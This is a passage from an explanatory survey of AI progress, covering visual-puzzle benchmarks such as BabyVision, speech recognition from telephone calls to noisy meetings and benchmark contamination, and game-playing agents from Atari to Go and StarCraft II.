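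*ZeroBench* (Roberts, Taesiri and colleagues, 2025) is less useful for this purpose, although writers often cite it as proof that models can't see. Its 100 elaborate questions were limited to ones that the leading models of the time had failed, which largely explains why all 20 models in the first evaluation scored zero. Many of the questions would also take a person a good deal of effort. As with ImageNet-Hard, selecting for model failures may also have let in questions whose answer key is wrong.

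To find puzzles that are easy for people, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) started *BabyVision* from textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. They picked about 100 example pictures, searched the web for similar ones and discarded any that relied on reading or cultural knowledge. Two experts had to agree on every answer. The final test has 388 questions of 22 kinds, and about two-thirds require a written answer, which makes lucky guesses less likely.

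Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, averaged 94.1%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored highest among the models in the first evaluation, with 49.7%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with 34.4%. The table gives results for some of the tasks.

| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the matching patterns | 92.7% | 61.4% | 25.7% |
| Count the blocks in a 3D stack | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
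| Find the way through a maze | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Follow tangled lines to their ends | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Say how a 3D object looks from another side | 93.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Continue a pattern of rotations | 100% | 55.0% | 65.0% |

The gaps are widest on tasks that require following a line or picturing hidden blocks, and narrower where a rule such as "turn each shape by 90 degrees" can replace looking closely. Each task has fewer than 18 questions on average, so one answer changes its score by more than five points, and small differences between the two models mean little.

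Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 children in each group. Most models did worse than the average three-year-old, and Gemini 3 Pro was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds. All the children came from one school and had 45 minutes, so the comparison with particular ages is rough. The adult figure is more reliable because the adults answered the whole test.

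BabyVision scores rose within months. Qwen, the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba, released Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026. It scored 65.7% from the picture alone, up from 28.9% for its predecessor, which also had 27 billion weights. When the new model could write and run code, it scored 85.6%. Code lets a model solve a visual puzzle in other ways, such as by enlarging part of the picture, counting pixels by colour or searching a maze systematically. With code, the model made fewer than half as many mistakes, but it still scored 8.5 points below the adults.

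The strongest models of late 2026 may do better still, but OpenAI's launch tables for GPT-6 Astra have no BabyVision score. They report large gains on other tasks that depend on fine detail and position. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 92.7% without tools on ScreenSpot-Pro, which asks for the location of a button or icon in screenshots of professional software. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 76.9%, and the best model scored 18.9% when the test came out in January 2025. On transcribing printed string quartets, where a note's height on the staff determines its pitch, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.19 out of 1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.84.

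Some widely used models are still worse at counting objects than at naming them. Roboflow's *Gemini 3.1 Pro vs Kimi K3* (2026), a comparison by a company that sells computer vision tools, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 100 for identifying things in pictures and 71.6 for counting them. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 81.3 and 46.0. Neither is the strongest model available, so these scores show how common products perform more than what the best models can do.

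### Do the failures show a lack of understanding?

One explanation for the puzzle failures is that multimodal models don't perceive shapes the way people do. Chen and colleagues argue that the models compress what they see into something like a verbal description, which can't express the exact curve of a line well. In one of their puzzles, three tangled lines join pieces of rubbish to coloured bins. Gemini 3 Pro traced the lines in words ("curves down", "goes up"), whereas a person can follow them by eye without describing them. The model switched from one line to another at a crossing and matched two of the three items to the wrong bin.

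The effect of model size seemed to support this view. Within one family of Qwen models, increasing the number of weights from 4 billion to 235 billion raised the BabyVision score only from 14.6% to 22.2%. Chen and colleagues inferred that further progress might require new designs or training methods, not just larger models.

High scores on harder-looking tests are weak evidence against these failures, because models can answer some of those tests' questions from knowledge, without using the image. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a model given no pictures still correctly answered 42.9% of the questions on MMMU, a set of college-level problems with pictures. Subject knowledge often lets a model guess what a diagram must show, but it doesn't help the model find where a tangled line ends.

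Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, asked models whether two circles overlapped and how often two lines crossed. Four leading models averaged 58%, though they were nearly perfect when the shapes were far apart. The team then trained simple classifiers on the output of the networks that process the image before it reaches the language model. The classifiers could recover the right answers, so the information was present in the visual input and the language model had failed to use it. This fits the idea of a bottleneck, but the bottleneck could also come from too little relevant training, since captions on the web seldom mention whether two circles touch.

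Chen and colleagues tried to avoid the need for an answer in words by having three image generators draw the solution on the picture. All three scored zero on the mazes and the tangled lines. If putting the answer into words were the only obstacle, drawing it should have helped. The result is only weak evidence of another obstacle, though, because image generators are different models and may fail to draw a precise path even when they can identify it.

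The evidence that gaps in training cause these failures is strongest for odd poses, where Fang and colleagues traced the improvement to more varied pictures. For the puzzles, the evidence is mainly the jump in scores between two Qwen models of the same size. Qwen says the newer model is built on the same architectural foundation as its earlier series, so a fundamental limit of the design can't have caused most of the earlier failures. General ability doesn't explain the jump either. In Qwen's comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 beat the new model by 40.0% to 30.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but scored only 12.6% on BabyVision.

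It is less clear how general the new skill is. From one Qwen model to the next, errors fell by 52% on BabyVision, but only by 11% on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, and by 8% on ERQA, which tests the spatial judgement a robot would need. A general improvement in vision should have helped more on the other two tests. The pattern looks more like the result of training on puzzles similar to BabyVision's, which have been public since January 2026, though Qwen doesn't say what the new model was trained on.

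Adversarial images don't fit either explanation neatly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) altered training pictures slightly so that a network mistook each one for another class, then labelled each picture with the mistaken class. To a person, the pictures looked mislabelled, with dogs labelled "cat", for example. Yet a new network trained only on these pictures classified ordinary, unaltered ones far better than chance. The invisible changes must therefore contain patterns that are associated with each class in ordinary photographs. A network that relies on these patterns has learned something true about the data that people neither see nor use, and more pictures of the same kind would only reinforce this. This may be why extra data has raised robust accuracy so much more slowly than it has raised accuracy on ObjectNet.

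To test whether models have learned the skills behind the BabyVision puzzles, researchers could use new tasks that require those skills in unfamiliar forms, such as tracing a pipe through a photograph of a boiler room. The results would be more informative than another rise in BabyVision scores. A model should do nearly as well on the new tasks if it has learned to follow lines and not just a style of puzzle.

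## How far did speech recognition improve, and where does it still fail?

Speech recognition has improved most on clear recordings of a single voice. On telephone conversations, deep networks cut errors by about a third in 2011, and by 2017 the best system made about as many mistakes as professional transcribers. Errors are still common when the microphones are far away and several people are talking. The winning system in a 2024 challenge had a word error rate of 33% on recordings of dinner parties in people's homes. Scores on popular public tests also overstate some recent progress, because several of the highest-scoring models reproduce mistakes from the tests' official transcripts.

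### How the older recognisers worked

Before 2011 most recognisers searched for the word sequence w that maximised P(w) × P(a | w). P(w) is how likely someone is to say those words, and P(a | w) is how likely the words are to produce the recorded sound a. "Write it down" and "right it down" sound the same, so the recogniser used P(w) to choose between them.

A language model estimated P(w) from counts of short word sequences in large collections of text. To estimate P(a | w), the program cut the recording into overlapping slices, typically 25 milliseconds long and starting every 10 milliseconds, and reduced each slice to a few dozen numbers describing its energy at different frequencies. A dictionary listed the speech sounds in each word, and each sound had beginning, middle and end states. A hidden Markov model (HMM) gave the probability of staying in a state for another slice or moving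 to the next, so one description of a word could match both fast and slow speech. A "t" sounds different in "tree" and "tap", so systems kept separate states for the same sound in different contexts, often thousands in all.

The program also used a Gaussian mixture to model how each state usually sounds. The mixture is a sum of bell-shaped curves fitted to the slices that belonged to that state in the training recordings.

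At first, deep networks replaced only the Gaussian mixtures. Such a network outputs the probability of each state given the sound, but the HMM needs the probability of the sound given the state. By Bayes' rule, dividing the network's probability for a state by how common that state is gives this second probability, up to a constant. Suppose the network gives 20% to a state that makes up 10% of all slices, and 10% to a state that makes up 1%. The ratios are 2 and 10, so the sound is better evidence for the rarer state. The HMM, the dictionary and the language model did not have to change.

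### Telephone speech up to 2017

Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues (2025) write in *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* that the older design matured around 2000. Progress on telephone conversations slowed over the next decade. The slowdown is hard to plot as a single curve because teams tested on different calls and their programs made different numbers of passes over each recording.

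*Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) ended the plateau by replacing the Gaussian mixtures with a deep network. The network cut the word error rate on one set of phone calls by a third, from 27.4% to 18.5%. A year later, AlexNet beat the ImageNet runner-up by a similar margin.

Most later results come from a test that NIST assembled in 2000. Half of it is from Switchboard, a collection of calls between strangers discussing a set topic, and half is from CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk freely. Seide and colleagues used different calls, so their 18.5% isn't directly comparable with these results. On the Switchboard half, the lowest published error rate was 8.0% by 2015, and Microsoft reached 5.8% in 2016 and 5.1% in 2017.

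Microsoft's *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) reports error rates for simpler versions of its system, which help show where the gains came from.

| System | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected deep network | 13.4% | 21.9% |
| Convolutional network covering longer stretches of sound | 10.4% | 16.9% |
| The same, with a description of each speaker's voice and training on whole sequences | 8.5% | 15.2% |
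| Full system, with neural language models and several networks combined | 5.8% | 11.0% |

The first row shows the same general type of network that produced the 2011 result. From there to the third row, better modelling of the sound cut the Switchboard error by about 37% (0.66 halvings). Better language models and the combination of several networks cut the remaining error by about 32% (0.55 halvings). In one trial, the error was 8.6% with a language model based on word counts and 7.4% with a neural language model that had also been trained on web text.

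The error rate on Switchboard fell from 5.8% to 5.1% in 2017, a 12% reduction. Microsoft attributed this to another type of acoustic network, a better way of combining networks, and a language model that used the whole conversation so far. Later gains were small. In 2021 an IBM team reached 5.0% with a much smaller training set, and judged that the best results had practically reached the test's limit.

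By then companies had mostly replaced the separate parts with end-to-end networks, which turn sound directly into text. Switchboard is also no longer the main benchmark. The *Open ASR Leaderboard*, a public ranking of speech recognisers, uses 12 other datasets.

### Did machines match human transcribers?

Microsoft announced in 2016 that its system had reached "human parity" on telephone conversations. Until then, researchers had usually quoted a 4% error rate for human transcribers, which came from a "personal communication" with no study behind it, so Microsoft measured the rate itself.

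Microsoft already paid a transcription firm to process dozens of hours of recordings a week. One person typed out each recording, and a second listened and corrected the text. One week, Microsoft included the NIST calls without telling the transcribers. They received the same short segments as the machine, with one side of the conversation at a time. Separating the speakers made the job easier, but it also removed the other person's replies, which can help a listener work out an unclear word.

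| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Professional transcribers, ordinary commercial work | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's 2016 system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Careful transcription, several people (2017) | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Microsoft's 2017 system | 5.1% | – |

The human error rate changed because the 2017 study, by IBM, used a more careful procedure with several transcribers. People agree more closely on the exact words when they take more care. *Achieving Human Parity* cites earlier measurements on other telephone calls, in which the error rate was 4.1% to 4.5% for extremely careful transcription and 9.6% for quick transcription. Human accuracy on this task therefore varies with how much time the transcribers spend.

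Microsoft's 2016 system beat human transcribers on Switchboard by one word in a thousand, far less than the difference a second careful listening makes. On CallHome, the careful human error rate was well below the machine's 11.0%, so the system had matched routine commercial work there but not the best human transcription. The journal version by Xiong, Droppo and colleagues was retitled *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* and described the human figure as a measure of "commercial bulk transcription".

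Xiong and colleagues found that people and the speech recognition system made similar common errors and had trouble with the same speakers. Judges found it very hard to tell which of two flawed transcripts a person had written. The errors differed mainly on small words such as "uh-huh", which signals that the listener is following, and "um", which marks a hesitation.

A "human error" in these studies is a disagreement with the official transcript, which people also wrote. Some of the remaining 5% is therefore a matter of opinion, much like ImageNet's disputed labels, and no system can be expected to remove it. The training transcripts were rougher still, since transcribers had produced most of them under the quick guidelines. The system's error rate still fell below 9.6%, probably because careless slips, unlike systematic mistakes, vary from one transcript to the next and largely cancel out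 over thousands of hours.

### Distant microphones and overlapping voices

A telephone is close to the speaker's mouth and usually carries one voice. In a meeting, a microphone on the table picks up echoes, background noise and several people, often at once. A useful transcript also has to show who said what, so the system must count the speakers and work out when each one is talking, a step called diarization.

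Cornell and colleagues reviewed two challenges on this problem, CHiME-7 in 2023 and CHiME-8 in 2024. Nine teams submitted 32 systems. Each system had to handle very different recordings without being told how the microphones were arranged. CHiME-8 added short office meetings to the three settings from CHiME-7.

The scoring is stricter than for telephone calls. A word assigned to the wrong speaker counts as two errors, a missing word in one person's transcript and an extra word in another's. A system that recognised all 100 words of a conversation but gave 10 of them to the wrong person would have an error rate of 20%. When Cornell and colleagues randomly shuffled the speakers' names in perfect transcripts, the error rate was 114%. Words must also appear within about five seconds of the right time.

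*Microphone Array Geometry Independent Multi-Talker Distant ASR* (Kamo, Tawara and colleagues, 2025) lists the error rates of the CHiME-8 winner and of the organisers' baseline, a ready-made system that teams could build on. The overlap column gives the share of each recording in which at least two people talk at once.

| Setting | Speakers | Microphones | Overlap | Baseline error | Winner's error |
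|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner party across several rooms (CHiME-6) | 4 | 24 | 27% | 73.8% | 33.1% |
| Dinner party in one room (DiPCo) | 4 | 35 | 25% | 57.1% | 19.9% |
| Interview (Mixer 6) | 2 | 10 | 14% | 23.2% | 10.9% |
| Office meeting (NOTSOFAR-1) | 4 to 8 | 7 | 30% | 72.0% | 14.6% |

Overlapping speech alone doesn't explain the ranking. The office meetings had the most overlap, but their error rate was less than half that of the CHiME-6 parties, where guests cooked, ate and moved between the kitchen and the living room. A team that built a system only for the office meetings reduced the error rate on them to about 11%.

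Many errors come from mistakes about who is speaking. Kamo and colleagues' system miscounted the speakers in 2 of the 23 interviews. In one, it treated one person as two, which raised the error rate to about 85% even though most of the words were right. Giving the system the correct number of speakers reduced its average error on the interviews from 13.8% to 10.8%. On the CHiME-6 party recordings, the correct number reduced it only from 34.0% to 32.0%.

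Better language modelling also helped less than it had with telephone speech. *STCON System for the CHiME-8 Challenge*, by Mitrofanov, Prisyach and colleagues, describes how the winning team used Llama 2, a large language model, to choose among candidate transcripts, which lowered the average error on the development recordings by only 0.4 points. By that stage, much of the missing information had to come from the audio. The rest of the winning system was elaborate. It ran 12 versions of the first diarization step for each microphone and merged the outputs of several speech recognisers. Even a much simpler entry from Kamo's team needed about two and a half hours to process an hour of audio.

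Progress on these tasks has been slow, but it has not stalled. The best CHiME-8 systems beat the best CHiME-7 systems overall on the three shared settings, even though they also had to handle the office meetings. On the AMI meetings, a set of office recordings from 2005, the best error rates are still above about 20% when the system must also identify the speakers. It is unclear how low the error could go, because the annotators who wrote the official transcripts also had recordings from microphones worn by the speakers, and the review gives no error rate for people who listen only to the distant microphones.

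### Good summaries from bad transcripts

Many people want the main points of a meeting more than an exact record. Cornell and colleagues therefore had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, write 200-word summaries of the office meetings from each team's transcripts. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rated the summaries from 1 to 5 on qualities such as relevance and factual consistency.

The transcripts' error rates ranged from about 11% to about 70%, but the ratings of the summaries varied little. Systems with more than 50% error produced summaries roughly as good as those from the best systems. One reason is that some of the errors are in filler such as "you know", which a summary doesn't need. The error rate also counts speaker mistakes twice, which makes some transcripts look worse than they read.

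The type of error matters, however. When Cornell and colleagues randomly deleted half the words from perfect transcripts, the error rate was also about 50%, but the summaries became noticeably worse. Random deletion removes names and decisions as readily as filler, and the real systems' errors were evidently less damaging. Across all the meetings, factual consistency fell most clearly as transcription errors rose. The test was also easy, because each meeting lasted about six minutes and a professional actor kept it on topic. A language model's rating is a weak check on whether a summary attributes a promise to the right person.

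### One voice across a noisy room

Distance and noise cause many errors even when only one person is speaking. For *FFASR*, Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026) recorded 15 people reading sentences in an echo-absorbing chamber, then used a physical simulation to compute how the recordings would sound in 14 furnished rooms with background noise. Because the sentences and speakers stay the same, differences in error come from the acoustics.

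The table shows the results for the 15 leading systems.

| Condition | Average error | Best system | Worst system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close microphone, no echo or noise | 4.4% | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| Room, speech at least 25 times as strong as the noise | 10.1% | 6.7% | 15.1% |
| Room, speech 6 to 16 times as strong | 20.5% | 13.9% | 29.5% |
| Room, speech at most 4 times as strong | 41.3% | 28.4% | 57.0% |

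The systems perform almost identically on clean recordings, but in the noisiest rooms the worst makes twice as many errors as the best. Error rates rise by another one to three percentage points when the speaker walks around. Some small models also invent text during quiet or noisy passages. Whisper-tiny, the smallest of OpenAI's Whisper models, produced so many extra words in the noisiest condition that its error rate reached 137%.

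The rooms are simulated, but Saini and colleagues checked the method in a real office, where the average error was 29.0% with measured echoes and 27.7% with simulated ones. The systems had only one microphone, while the CHiME teams could combine up to 35. The results are therefore closer to what a single phone or speaker on a table can achieve than to the limit for a well-equipped meeting room.

### Accents and dialects

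When Microsoft matched the error rate of careful human transcribers in 2017, it listed accented speech among the problems still to solve, along with distant microphones and languages with little training data. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) measured one such weakness in five commercial recognisers, whose error rates averaged 35% on interviews with Black Americans and 19% on interviews with white Americans. The gap was just as large when speakers from both groups said identical phrases, so the cause was pronunciation, not word choice or grammar. The most likely explanation is that the training recordings included too few Black speakers.

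Newer systems have probably reduced these errors, although recent rankings make this hard to confirm. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) includes CORAAL, a collection of interviews with speakers of African American English that Koenecke's team also used. But the paper reports only an average across CORAAL and three other collections of long recordings, which doesn't show whether the gap between groups has closed. The best system in March 2026, ElevenLabs Scribe v2, had an average error of 7.3%. Its error on CORAAL was therefore at most about 29%, the figure if it had made no mistakes on the other three collections, and was probably far lower.

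*FFASR* provides limited evidence about foreign accents. Thirteen of its 15 speakers are not native speakers of English, and the leading systems still averaged 4.4% error on the clean recordings. However, Saini and colleagues had discarded a quarter of the original recordings for mispronunciations, hesitations and other defects, which would have removed some of the hardest speech. They designed the test to measure the effect of rooms, and it includes too few native speakers for a comparison.

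### High scores from repeating the test's mistakes

On short English recordings, the leaderboard's top ten systems had average error rates between 5.4% and 6.1% in March 2026. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues at the voice AI company Hume AI give a reason to distrust such small differences in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026). They tested whether the output of 11 openly available models matches the audio or the official transcript when the two differ.

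One study concentrated on VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches whose transcripts contain many mistakes. The researchers ran four models and flagged every place where all four disagreed with the transcript in the same way. This produced 1,113 corrections, affecting about 3% of the words. People who had separately corrected some of the transcripts had made 93% of the same changes.

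The six models with the lowest error rates on VoxPopuli (5.4% to 5.8%) repeated 18% to 30% of the mistakes in the official transcripts. Models with error rates of 6.5% or more repeated at most 10%. For example, speakers often begin with "thank you, Mr President", but the transcripts tend to leave this out, and so did the models with the lowest error rates.

If 3% of the words in the reference transcript are wrong, a model that transcribed every word correctly would still have a measured error rate of about 3%. By rough arithmetic, a model that repeats 18% to 30% of those errors lowers its measured error by about 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points, and one that repeats 10% lowers it by about 0.3. The difference could account for a good part of the gap between the two groups, which is at least 0.7 points.

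Lebryk and colleagues also silenced spoken numbers, such as the "50" in a sentence about 50 experts. On the public tests, the models most prone to filling in the gap produced the exact missing number about 40% of the time. Taken alone, this is weaker evidence, because the rest of a sentence can help a model guess, and the rates were only slightly lower on new recordings. But for several models, the audio made the missing number easier to predict when the voice was a synthetic copy of a speaker from the test. This advantage nearly disappeared when an ordinary synthetic voice read the same sentence.

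A third check used spellings that sound identical, such as "anyone" and the older "any one". Both appear in the transcripts of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. Eight of the 11 models switched between the two spellings to match the transcript more often than chance would explain.

The models could still transcribe the disputed words. When Lebryk and colleagues played only a short stretch around a phrase, several models got it right. Adding eight seconds of unrelated conversation to the end of a parliamentary clip made five of them stop repeating most of the mistakes, while adding eight seconds of real VoxPopuli audio to imitations of newer parliamentary speakers raised the rate of repeated mistakes by 4 to 10 points. In three models, suppressing a single pattern of internal activity removed most of the behaviour. These models had evidently learned to recognise the sound of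 the test and then follow the habits of its transcripts.

It is unknown how the models learned to repeat these mistakes. Many of the speakers in the public version of the VoxPopuli test also appear in its training set, but the models repeated mistakes no more often for those speakers than for others. Developers may have picked the model versions that scored best on the test, or the test recordings may have leaked into the training data. The models that repeated the most mistakes had generally trained on less speech, often under a million hours. Qwen's recogniser, which seldom repeated them, trained on 40 million hours.

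The method also favours the four judging models and others like them, because it counts only mistakes that those four avoided. Lebryk and colleagues reduced this bias by scoring each judge on mistakes that the other three had flagged, and found a similar pattern with the human corrections.

The leaderboard's results also suggest that a lead on short clips doesn't always carry over to long recordings. Nvidia's Canary Qwen, one of the six models that repeated the most mistakes, had an average error of 5.6% on short clips, compared with 7.4% for Whisper Large v3. On long recordings, both had an error of 11.2%. Part of that change may come from the different ways the two systems split up long audio.

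## How far did game playing improve, and what stayed hard?

Games are scored automatically, so their results avoid the label errors that affect tests of images and speech. Progress was very large. In 2013 a deep network learned seven Atari games from the screen, and in 2020 one learning method beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual set. Go programs beat the best human players in 2016 and 2017. Learning an unfamiliar game as quickly as a person does stayed hard for longer. On ARC-AGI-3, a test made of such games, leading models scored under 1% in the spring of 2026. The best score reached 100% in November, under favourable conditions.

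These games differ in how much perception they require. An Atari agent receives only the screen's pixels and has to find the ball, walls and enemies in them. A Go program receives the exact position of every stone, so its results show how far learning and search can go when there is nothing to recognise.

### Learning Atari from the screen

DeepMind's program for Atari, the deep Q-network (DQN), shrinks each frame to 84 by 84 grey pixels and gives the last four frames to a small convolutional network, since one frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving. For each joystick action, the network estimates how many points the agent will go on to collect if it takes that action now. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally it takes a random one so that it can discover moves whose estimates are too low.

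The program has no labels to learn from, so it corrects each estimate with a later one. Suppose the network puts the value of firing at 10 points. The agent fires, earns 1 point and reaches a new screen, where the best action has an estimated value of 12. Future points count for 1% less with each step of delay, so a better estimate for firing would have been 1 + 0.99 × 12, or 12.88. Training adjusts the weights to move the estimate towards 12.88. Over millions of such corrections, credit for a point spreads back to the actions that led to it.

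A network that learns from its own estimates can become unstable, and DeepMind used two methods to prevent this. The program stored the last million steps of play and trained on random samples from them, because consecutive frames are nearly identical. It also calculated its training targets with an older copy of the network, updated only periodically, so that the targets didn't shift every time the network changed.

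The 2013 version of DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) beat a human expert on three of the seven Atari games it was tested on. The 2015 version learned 49 games, using the same settings but a separate network for each. On a scale where random play is 0% and a professional tester is 100%, it scored above 75% on 29 games, with results ranging from about 2,500% at Video Pinball to zero at Montezuma's Revenge.

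### The games with rare rewards

Later agents quickly raised the average score but made almost no progress on a few games. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) reports that the two strongest earlier agents, R2D2 and MuZero, beat the human baseline on 52 and 51 of the 57 games. Their human-normalized scores exceeded 1,000% on some games, but where they fell short of the baseline, they often learned nothing.

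In Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Private Eye and Venture, an agent may need hundreds of actions to earn its first points. Trying actions at random almost never works over sequences that long. If an agent had to make 100 choices in a row, each with an even chance of being right, it would get them all right about once in 10^30 attempts. Skiing is hard for a different reason, which is that the agent receives its score only at the bottom of the hill. Each missed gate adds five seconds, but the agent can't tell from the score which earlier actions were to blame.

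DeepMind's Agent57 makes up for the lack of points with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. The bonus is the product of two numbers. The first is high when the screen differs from those already seen in the current round, and it fades within the round. The second stays between 1 and 5. It is high when the screen is rare across all of training, and it fades over many rounds. The agent tries to maximise the game's points plus β times the bonus, where β controls how much it explores.

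The important setting for delayed rewards is the discount, which shrinks the value of future points at each step. With a discount of 0.99, points 1,000 steps away count for 0.004% of their value and hardly affect the agent's choices. With 0.9999, they count for 90%. Agent57 trains with 32 combinations of β and discount at once. Before each round, a simple rule usually picks the combination that has scored best recently, but sometimes tries others.

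Agent57 was the first agent to beat the baseline on all 57 games. Some of the progress didn't require new methods. R2D2 improved on Solaris, another game with delayed rewards, when the team doubled the length of the gameplay sequences used to train it. None of these changes improved the agent's vision. Montezuma's Revenge has graphics as simple as those of games that DQN had mastered by 2015, so perception was probably not the main obstacle.

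### The human baseline and the amount of practice

The human baseline came mostly from a professional tester who had practised each game for about two hours. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledge that it may understate what people can do. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, compared agents with human world records instead. On a scale where random play is 0% and the record is 100%, Agent57 averages 126%. A few very high scores can raise this average, so it doesn't show that Agent57 usually breaks records. An agent that scored 50% on 50 games and 670% on the other seven would also average 126%.

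Fan concludes that the agents were still far from superhuman. Human records are a demanding standard, since each is the best attempt by anyone who has ever tried. Fan also helped develop GDI, a rival method that averages 154% on the new scale. But the objection to the word "superhuman" is sound, because a score above 100% on the usual scale shows only that an agent beat a moderately practised player.

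The amount of practice is a more serious objection. Agent57 trained on about 100 billion frames per game, which Fan converts to 52.7 years of continuous play, longer than Atari games had existed. The tester practiced for two hours, less than 1/200,000 of that time.

Later agents needed far less play. Rainbow, from 2017, combined several improvements to DQN and scored much higher with the same amount of play. In 2022 DeepMind's MEME, a modified Agent57, beat the human baseline on all 57 games with 390 million frames. Agent57 had needed nearly 80 billion to beat it on the last game. Other researchers limited their agents to about two hours of play, to match the human tester's practice time, and in 2023 an agent called BBF reached human level on average within that limit.

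| Year | Agent | Play per game | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | DQN | 38 days | median of 79% on 57 games |
| 2017 | Rainbow | 38 days | median of 223% on 57 games |
| 2020 | Agent57 | about 53 years | above 100% on all 57 games |
| 2022 | MEME | 75 days | above 100% on all 57 games |
| 2023 | BBF | 2 hours | about 100% on average on 26 games |

The two-hour test leaves out Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Skiing and Solaris, so the last row doesn't show that an agent can learn the hardest games that quickly. Agents that need less play also don't necessarily need less computing, because they train many times on each stored frame. Even so, a 200-fold cut in play over two years is a large improvement, and the count of games beaten could not show it because that count had already reached its maximum.

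### What more hardware bought in Go

Constantin's 2017 survey, the one with the withdrawn claim about ImageNet, also covered Go. The researcher Miles Brundage had plotted the strength of DeepMind's AlphaGo against the hardware it ran on. Constantin concluded from the chart that exponential growth in hardware had produced at most roughly linear growth in Elo rating. In the measurements DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2016, the program had two seconds per move.

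| Graphics processors | Ordinary processors | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2,181 |
| 2 | 48 | 2,738 |
| 4 | 48 | 2,850 |
| 8 | 48 | 2,890 |
| 64 | 428 | 2,937 |
| 112 | 764 | 3,079 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3,140 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3,168 |

The rating rose by 430 points as the number of graphics processors increased from 2 to 280, which is about seven doublings, or 60 points per doubling. A player with a 60-point advantage wins about 59% of games. The gains per doubling were uneven, partly because the larger versions ran on many machines instead of one, but "roughly linear, or less" is a fair description.

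As with ImageNet, whether this looks like diminishing returns depends on the scale. Each 60 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.4, so each doubling of hardware raised the odds by the same proportion. This is why Constantin could also write that in games, exponential growth in resources brings exponential improvement in performance.

More importantly, the chart shows only the effect of extra hardware, not of better training. AlphaGo's networks suggest promising moves and estimate who is winning, and a search program uses them to explore possible continuations. In these measurements the networks stayed the same, and extra hardware only made the search larger. The next versions of AlphaGo improved far more through better training than this one did through extra hardware.

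| Version | Hardware used in play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | 176 graphics processors | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | 48 TPUs (Google's AI chips) | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

At 60 rating points per doubling, the 2,041-point gain from the first version to the last would have required about 34 doublings, or 17 billion times as much hardware. Instead, the number of chips fell from 176 to 4, though each was faster. AlphaGo Zero's network scored 3,055 without any search, nearly as high as the 2015 version running on 176 chips. Ratings based on games between related programs can exaggerate differences in strength, but an early AlphaGo Zero won all 100 of its games against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

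AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing itself. Its successor, AlphaZero, applied the same approach to chess and shogi as well as Go, and used 5,000 TPUs to generate practice games. In Go it won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero, equivalent to a lead of about 78 Elo points. This gain was much smaller than the earlier one that came from changing the method.

Experiments that vary training compute within one method again show steady Elo gains per doubling. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex on small boards. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points, or 150 per doubling, until gains levelled off near perfect play. Training and search could also replace each other. A program trained with ten times the compute needed about a fifteenth as much compute during play to reach the same strength. In 2022,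 Neumann and Gros found the same straight-line relation between Elo and the logarithm of training compute in Connect Four and Pentago.

The reading of the AlphaGo data was therefore right about the shape of the curve for a fixed method, but it was a poor guide to how fast Go programs would improve. Constantin had noted that doing better would take new algorithms, and researchers kept developing them. KataGo, an open-source program from 2019, learned Go with about a fiftieth of the computing that comparable earlier systems needed.

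A program with a very high rating can still have a basic weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games. Its main strategy was to get KataGo to form a ring of stones, and KataGo did not detect that the ring was in danger of capture. The attacking program was otherwise weak enough for amateurs to beat. KataGo's failure resembles the errors classifiers make on deliberately altered images, except that KataGo had perfect information about the board.

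### StarCraft II and Dota 2

StarCraft II and Dota 2 are video games in which opponents act at the same time and see only part of the map. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active StarCraft II players, and OpenAI Five beat the reigning Dota 2 world champions 2–0. Both programs received structured data from the game, such as each unit's position and health, so these results, like those in Go, provide little evidence about progress in vision.

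OpenAI Five and AlphaStar also relied on huge amounts of practice. OpenAI Five played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota 2, and its matches allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. AlphaStar began by imitating human games, then played against versions of itself. Neither could simply move to another game. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats mastery of one game and transfer to another as separate achievements. Even DreamerV3, which used the same settings on more than 150 tasks, trained a new network for each one.

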